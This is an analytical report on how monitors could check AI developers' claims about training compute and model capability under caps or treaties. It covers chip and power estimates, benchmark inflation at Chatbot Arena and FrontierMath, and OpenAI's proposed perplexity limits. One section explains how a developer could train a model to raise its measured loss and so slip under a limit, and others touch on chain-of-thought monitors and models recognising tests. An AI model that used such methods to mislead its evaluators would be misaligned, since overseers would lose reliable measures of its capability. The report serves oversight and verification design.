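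Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from one in February 2025, xAI's Grok-3, to around 30 by the start of 2027. That forecast may be too high if most models from a leading company like Anthropic stayed below that threshold. But Anthropic's statement covers only its own models, while the forecast covers every developer's.

Nesov's estimates provide a clearer measure of the error. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series, or at least the later models in it, with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less than 10^26, and changed his assumptions:

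| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Implied tokens | Implied compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The estimate fell by a factor of four although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. Model size affects the estimate twice, because a larger model has more parameters and, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, is also trained on more tokens. Nesov's original guess would have been at least three times too high if these models were below the line. That is respectable for an estimate based on prices and hardware, but an error of that size is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a cap.

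The revised guess does not confirm what Anthropic said, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it. Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a similar weakness. In March 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick published a correction, reproduced in Willison (2025), after Anthropic told him that 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI then used Anthropic's comments on cost in its estimate. A monitor would find that this estimate agreed with the company's claim, but both rest on Anthropic's word.

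If true, the disclosure is good evidence that outsiders can overestimate compute. It would be much better evidence if Anthropic named the models and published their active parameter counts and the number of tokens used in each stage of training. The company also had a policy interest in the result, because it has been asking legislators since June to lower the usual threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

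### What the disclosure means for a compute cap

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he says have produced most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. If he is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would do little to slow AI progress.

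States could set a lower cap, but it would be harder to enforce. A developer needs about 33,000 H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 35% utilisation. They would draw about 46 megawatts, including servers and cooling, by Epoch AI's formula for power use. With a cap of 10^25, the monitor would have to look for about 3,300 chips drawing 4.6 megawatts, a site smaller than many ordinary data centres.

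On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and gave the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A treats this as safe because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to use the advances. If much smaller clusters are enough, some of them may already be outside the monitors' view. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

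Nesov was less worried. He thought the level of concern should depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then have made training about three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. He expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These figures are guesses, and Nesov had just cut another estimate by a factor of four, but his reasoning is sound because efficiency gains lower the compute needed for a given capability without making it negligible.

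Each time training becomes three times as efficient, states must lower a cap on training compute to a third of its old level to keep the same capability out of reach. A cap on single runs also doesn't cover the compute that developers use for experiments and synthetic data, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A limit on a company's total compute would cover these uses, but the monitor would then need to know how many chips the company has.

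### Checking claims against power, chips and spending

Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's computing resources from the power capacity it has disclosed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the company said its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. A simple calculation gives a similar result. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.9 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million H100s, and the equivalent would be higher with newer chips, which do more work per watt.

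This is an unusually good estimate, but it cannot show whether OpenAI kept to a cap. At 35% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, so the company could break the cap many times a year using only a small part of its computing capacity. Electricity use is much more informative about small sites. A data centre that draws 5 megawatts could hold about 3,600 H100s, which would need about two and a half years to reach 10^26, so a monitor could almost rule out a violation there without knowing what the chips were used for.

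When a company does not disclose its power use, an analyst can look for evidence of it in satellite images, which show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and in permits for grid connections or backup generators, which give the planned power supply. But a permit may describe a site that the company will not finish for years, and a completed building may be half empty. The analyst also has to guess the type of chip. Nvidia's newer B200 has a 16-bit peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, according to *Thomson*, which is more than twice that of the H100.

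Sales and customs data are more useful for whole countries than for companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year, so the data must also be recent.

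Smuggling is a more serious problem, since the chips most likely to support a secret project are also the most likely to be missing from official records. An October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over a month.

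Company accounts are even less informative about a single model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, which would cost about $160 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Anthropic's spending that quarter could therefore have paid for roughly 60 such runs. But the money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so the total does not contradict Kaplan and is consistent with almost any claim about an individual model.

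The table lists the main error in each kind of evidence. A monitor may face several of these errors at once, and their effects can multiply.

| Evidence | What it covers | Main source of error | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power capacity | A company | Whether OpenAI's figure includes Microsoft's use of its models | Up to 25% |
| Satellite images and power permits | A site | Unknown type of chip | More than 2 times in speed per chip |
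| Chip sales and import records | A country | Data that are a year old | About 3 times |
| Chip sales and import records | A country | Smuggling | Perhaps $3 billion of chips on one route |
| Company accounts | A company | Price per chip-hour, if between $2 and $4 | 2 times, before dividing the total among uses |

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of American export controls. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated a total of about 50,000, but they thought it was a mix of around 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and a larger number of H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

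DeepSeek's and Wang's chip counts could both be right, although many people took Wang's larger number as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about V3. DeepSeek had said how many chips it used for that one model, while Wang was talking about how many it had. The published parameter and token counts imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,048 H800s could perform in 54 days at an ordinary level of utilisation, so those figures don't require a larger cluster.

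The cost figures are compatible in the same way. Buying 50,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, about 270 times DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek's figure is the notional cost of renting chips for one official training run, while $1.5 billion would buy chips that could be used for years.

The number of chips DeepSeek has matters more for what it could do next. With 50,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 67 days. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, which have about a seventh of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the same run would take about 137 days. Two analysts could agree on the number of chips and still disagree by a factor of two about how soon DeepSeek could exceed a cap.

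Public records could not easily settle which chips DeepSeek had. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so sales records might confirm that DeepSeek's suppliers had them, but those records would not include smuggled H100s. Satellite images would not help much either. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported would draw less than 3 megawatts and 50,000 H100s would draw about 69, but DeepSeek could have spread the H100s over several sites or rented some from other companies.

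## Reading claims about what a model can do

A monitor with a good estimate of training compute still can't be sure what the finished model can do. The main public evidence is benchmark scores, and one model can get very different scores on the same questions depending on how the developer runs the test. So a limit such as "50% on this benchmark" means little until the parties agree on how to run the test.

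### How developers produce a score

A developer puts each question into a prompt, runs the model, extracts an answer from the output, marks it right or wrong, and reports the percentage of right answers. Several choices in this process can change that percentage.

The prompt may contain worked examples, advice on method or instructions for formatting the answer. A model that solves a problem but formats the answer wrongly may get no credit, so a better prompt can raise the score of an unchanged model.

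Extra attempts can raise a model's score much further. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one try. If the developer allows five independent tries and counts a problem as solved when any try succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Both figures describe the same model accurately. The higher one is often more relevant for a ceiling, because a user who can recognise a right answer, for instance by running the code, can keep trying.

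Some developers also let the model search the web or run programs during a test. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI reported faster progress on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without external tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A monitor that relied on WeirdML V2 alone would have missed the acceleration.

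A model's thinking budget is the amount of compute it may use on a question before it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes how OpenAI presented results for its reasoning models o1 and o3 on charts where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. A straight line on such a chart means that each gain of the same size takes several times more compute than the last. The article argues that o1's chart alone gives little evidence that the model was doing better than brute force. A company's top score may come from a thinking budget that few customers would pay for, although a government might.

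Test questions can also leak into the training data. If a model can really solve half of a 100-question test but has memorised 20 of the answers, it will score about 60%. Outsiders usually cannot correct for this, because no company in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

When reading a published score, an analyst should ask:

1. Exactly which model did the developer test, and can anyone outside the company use it?
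2. Which edition of the benchmark did the developer use, and how many questions did it contain? On a 100-question test, chance alone can move a score of 50% by about ten points either way.
3. Does the score count one attempt, or the best or most common answer from several?
4. What tools and thinking budget did the model have, and what did each answer cost?
5. Could the model have seen the questions, and how does it do on questions written after its training?
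6. How many versions did the developer test before choosing which score to publish?

Companies often leave the last question unanswered, although it can change a result even if every individual test was fair.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

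*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many private versions at once and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and another 16 on the image leaderboard, while Google had ten.

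Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

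Two copies give only a small advantage. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, with the same margin of error as Aya-Vision-8B, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. Real differences between the versions would have added to that. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper is inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20 versions. The direction of the bias is much better established than its size.

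Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts Arena users type, which it can train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A higher Arena score can thus reflect training on Arena data more than general ability.

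Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that the Arena was showing their model to users less often than rival models. That gives them an interest in the result, but the experiment with identical copies does not depend on anyone's good faith, and others could repeat it.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta entered

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. A note on its chart mentioned this, but the public could download only a different version. When the Arena added the public version, it ranked about 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters.

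In January 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun was leaving the company and had not led the Llama 4 team, so this is not a formal admission by Meta. It is still much stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion, because he was a senior insider and his account matched what the leaderboard had already shown.

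Anyone could download Llama 4 and test it, and outsiders found the difference within days. If Meta had offered the model only through its own servers, outsiders would have found it harder to tell which version they were using.

### OpenAI's first o3 score on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics. At the time, no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

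At least three things had changed between the two tests:

- OpenAI had used an unusually large thinking budget for its headline score, as it said at the time. Its chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch AI's later result, for a more modest setting.
- Epoch AI used a newer edition of FrontierMath with 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier one with 180.
- The model itself was different. OpenAI had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use, and the organisers of another benchmark, ARC-AGI, confirmed that it was not the o3 they had tested in December.

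Nobody has published how much each change contributed to the 15-point gap, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's first figure was false. A country could use a similar gap to dispute an alleged breach. If an agreement had capped FrontierMath scores at 20%, OpenAI would have exceeded the limit in December with a model it had not released, but complied in April with the model it sold.

The public learned only after the December announcement that OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI was holding back some problems for independent testing. A monitor would not want to use a test that one party had paid for and seen in advance, though these facts are not evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions.

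### Merging many scores into one index

A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, so Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combined 37 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index treats benchmarks a little like school exams of different difficulty. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

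where each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then appear on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. The scale itself is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

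The formula also shows why a saturated benchmark, one on which the best models get nearly everything right, cannot support a ceiling. Take two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.2, and two models with capabilities of 150 and 160:

| | Model at 150 | Model at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Harder benchmark (difficulty 155) | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The models differ by fewer than two questions in a hundred on the easier benchmark, so a couple of mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference. Whether a model stayed under a 99% ceiling on that test would depend mostly on luck. A 50% ceiling on the harder benchmark would clearly separate the two models, but the parties would have to replace it once every new model scored well above 50%.

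Using the index avoids having to replace the whole limit each time a benchmark becomes too easy, but the index has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model had complied. The range is nearly seven points wide, or about five months of progress at Epoch AI's estimated frontier trend of 16.6 points a year. An agreement would have to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the range counts.

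The index also has every weakness of the scores it is built from. When Epoch AI adds benchmarks or models, the software recalculates all the values, so an old model's value may change even if the model is the same. The parties would need to use one fixed edition of the index, or a recalculation might put a compliant model in breach.

### How log-perplexity works

OpenAI has proposed a measure that does not use test questions at all. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is calculated on a base model, which is a model after pretraining but before the later stages of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, an evaluator shows the model a text and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

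log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

If the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.5, the result would be about 0.69. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. A perfect predictor would score zero on the logarithmic scale, but no model can reach that on ordinary text because people do not write predictably enough.

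Log-perplexity has advantages for a treaty. It cannot saturate at 100%, it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and it keeps changing as models improve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on log-perplexity does not loosen as developers learn to pretrain models more efficiently.

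However, a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong token a slightly higher one. It is always wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.80. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 three times out of four and 0.01 the fourth time. It is right 75% of the time, but its log-perplexity is 1.23 because giving the correct token a very low probability even occasionally raises the average sharply.

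### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reported the log-perplexity of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. OpenAI measured all the models on a fixed set of text taken from its own code and kept out of training.

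overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models scored below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit and on a concrete safety milestone they must reach before crossing it, then set further limits in the same way. His example milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He wants these limits because he expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

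*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's passage on common limits in full. The passage bases the limits on perplexity "and other measurements", which it does not name. Three people at OpenAI soon told critics that the company was not making a specific proposal. An analyst should therefore treat the published losses as claims about particular models, and the common limits as an invitation to negotiate.

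### How fast the loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out the newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

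*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a LessWrong user, argued that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation for the steep line, which is that OpenAI might have been catching up through several larger training runs in close succession. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

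OpenAI's chart fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took about three and a half years, the average rate was roughly 0.04 a year, twice METR's earlier rate but about a quarter of its later one. Data from a few more models should show which explanation is better. Until then, a monitor that needs to know how soon OpenAI might reach a limit should plan for the faster rate, because underestimating the rate would be worse than overestimating it.

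The measurement might also have distorted the curve, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspected. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text. OpenAI also may not have corrected for the fact that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

### Why tokens make losses hard to compare

A tokeniser is the software that divides text into tokens, and developers design their own. One tokeniser might treat a long word as a single token while another splits it into three. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them will usually have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well.

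An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two models read the same file, and an evaluator divides each model's loss by the average length of its tokens in bytes (a byte is about one letter of English):

| | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 4 | 0.175 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 3 | 0.200 |

Model B has the better published figure but is worse at predicting the file. An agreement that set a minimum loss of 0.65 per token would stop Model B and let the stronger Model A continue. The developer of Model A could also move further from the limit, without making the model weaker, by using longer tokens. If the tokens were five bytes long and the loss per byte stayed the same, the loss would be 0.875 per token.

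Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic would then have to ask for a correction to a rule its competitor had proposed. OpenAI's staff replied that the adjustment was easy. For tokenisers alone they are right, because dividing by bytes is simple arithmetic that anyone with the file can repeat.

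Even when loss is divided by bytes, the choice of file can favor some models over others. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a model that has trained on more code will do better on a file of code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. At the small scale they studied, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. If data matters that much at the frontier too, a company's loss may partly reflect how closely its training data resembles the test file.

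### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model to the company's latest internal ones (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). He warned that readers could compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A monitor should compare percentage changes, because the same improvement per byte produces a larger absolute fall in per-token loss for a model with longer tokens.

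Kaplan supports tracking loss, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. His evidence combines loss with a capability index that Anthropic calculates internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
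| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by 12 points. Pachocki also writes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. The measure therefore leaves out much of what makes reasoning models useful and potentially dangerous.

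Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would react. They could adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, which would let them avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. He also expects a shift towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks would carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

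Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what governments worry about, but measuring them requires tests that have the same problems as other benchmarks. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, also prefers tests of what models do, such as whether they respect the limits on their access to a computer system.

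### How much post-training escapes a loss limit

Kaplan chose his examples to make a point, so a broader sample is useful. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on new text, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date.

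Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. On these figures, about 52% of the progress would have continued with the loss held fixed, though the 95% range is wide, from 35% to 75%. A slowdown of that size may be worthwhile, but a monitor could not treat a constant loss as evidence that capability had stopped rising.

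Kaplan's figures suggest that even more progress could fall outside the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost the same loss and scored ten points higher, a rate of 15 points a year. From GPT-4o to o3, the rate was about 24 points a year. These comparisons use Anthropic's index and come from the period when reasoning models first appeared, so neither is a fair average. But Ivanov's estimate may still be too low, because no company in the sample was under a limit on loss. Developers that could no longer improve their pretraining would have more reason to invest in other ways to improve their models.

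A common objection, raised by Ord, is that OpenAI's use of code would exaggerate recent progress because newer models train on more of it. In Ivanov's sample, however, the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the main result. Individual datasets agreed less closely, so it would be safer to base a limit on a mixture of several than on a single file.

### Raising the loss on purpose

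A company under a limit would want its model's loss to look high, and could easily arrange this. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

In a subtler version, a developer could train a model with a true loss of 0.70 to give a probability of one in a million to a harmless token that makes up 1% of the test text, such as a particular kind of line break. Each time that token appears, it would add 13.8 to the total loss instead of about 0.70, so the average would rise to 0.83. At the rate METR found for 2026, that would hide about ten months of progress.

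An evaluator who saw the loss for every token would spot this trick immediately, because almost all the extra loss would be in one place. A developer could spread the errors out, but it would have to make the model slightly worse at predicting many things, or restore its abilities later. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities they care about, and preferred limits on compute or a delay before deployment. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

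Ivanov could measure loss directly because the base models were available to download, though one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was too large for the available machine. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do the same for their leading models. Customers get the finished model, usually without the full set of probabilities needed to calculate loss, and the base model stays inside the company. Unless outside testers gain access to the base model, a monitor has only the loss figure that the developer measured with its own software on text it chose.

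## Judging why a company would overclaim or underclaim

A developer that measures its own model with its own software can publish a false figure with little risk that an outsider will catch it, so the monitor has to consider what the company would gain from doing so. An overclaim states more capability or compute than is true, and an underclaim states less. Companies have reasons for both, most of them unrelated to a treaty.

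### Who reads a claim

The table shows which way each audience usually pushes a company's claims:

| Audience | Claims about capability | Claims about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Up | Little effect |
| Investors | Up | Up to show scale, or down to show thrift |
| Recruits | Up | Up, because researchers want chips to work with |
| Rival companies | Up to discourage them, or silence | Silence |
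| Regulators with compute thresholds | Down for dangerous abilities | Down, to just below the threshold |
| Export-control officials | Up, if the company wants to show that controls have failed | Down, if it has chips it should not have |
| Treaty monitor | Down, under a capability ceiling | Down, under a compute cap |

Without a limit on capability, companies usually have more reason to overclaim than to underclaim, because their money comes from customers and investors. A limit can reverse this. Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a model's true score is 157. Its developer might have wanted the public to believe the score was 160 before the limit, but would now want the monitor to believe it was 154. An analyst who had learned to adjust company scores downward would now be correcting in the wrong direction.

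A company's reasons for misstating its capabilities depend on when it makes the claim. A compute figure from 2024 is unlikely to be an attempt to fool a treaty monitor, since hardly anyone expected a treaty then. Just before a limit on growth begins, companies are tempted to overstate their capabilities. If they may improve by 10% a year from a declared starting point, a company that overstates its starting point by 20% gains almost two years of growth. Governments may also want rivals to think them stronger than they are, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about Soviet missiles, and they could encourage their companies to boast too.

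A public statement reaches all these audiences at once, which can keep a company honest. If the company exaggerates a model's abilities to impress investors, it also alarms the monitor, and if it plays them down to reassure the monitor, it disappoints investors. When the two effects roughly cancel, the company has little to gain by lying, even though neither audience could have trusted it in private. But a second audience can also discourage disclosure, since a company might tell a regulator privately about a dangerous ability but keep quiet if its investors would hear too. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, an experimental study, found that adding a listener changed what senders communicated in the way the theory predicts, and that departures from the theory tended to disappear as participants gained experience.

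This discipline works much better for capability than for compute. A company can please almost everyone by claiming high capability and low compute together, because customers get a good model, investors see low spending, and the monitor sees compliance. DeepSeek's account of V3 fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. That doesn't make either claim false, but few readers had any motive to object that the compute figures were too low.

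### When silence gives a seller away

Economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller keeps quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie.

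If the label on a box of apples reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers can foresee this reasoning, so each does best by disclosing the true number. Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer treats any missing information as bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

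Under a compute cap, the same logic would apply starting with the smallest training run. Its developer would publish the run's size to show that it had complied. The developer with the next smallest run would then publish to avoid being grouped with those with larger runs, and so on. In the end only violators would stay silent, and a monitor could identify them without inspecting anything.

AI companies do not meet the assumptions. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a claim afterwards, as they can by counting apples, and contrasts such claims with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but they have no way to measure the training compute of a closed model, even when the company gives a precise figure. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding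 something back, but a monitor that has never heard of an internal model does not know that its model card is missing.

Honest companies also have good reasons to withhold information. An apple seller loses nothing by labelling a box, but a developer that publishes its training details helps its rivals. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. No country had yet proposed a treaty cap that OpenAI might have wanted to evade.

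Milgrom's second version of the model fits model cards better. In it, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer ran 20 equally difficult tests and published five scores, the lowest of which was 70%. A customer should assume the other 15 were 70% or less. Under a capability ceiling, the developer would prefer to publish its lowest scores, and a monitor should assume the unpublished scores were at least as high as the highest published one. The monitor can do this only if it knows how many tests the developer ran.

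Events in November and December 2026 looked a little like Grossman's chain of disclosures. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Raschka called it "great and rare transparency". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI. But Anthropic was also responding to a policy proposal it disagreed with. It also used its own units, so outsiders could not rank the two companies, and a weaker company would have felt little of the pressure to disclose that drives Grossman's result.

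### When talk costs nothing

Grossman and Milgrom assume that the speaker cannot lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the opposite case, in which the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check. It shows that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will reveal only a rough range. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in one of the proofs but confirms the theorem.

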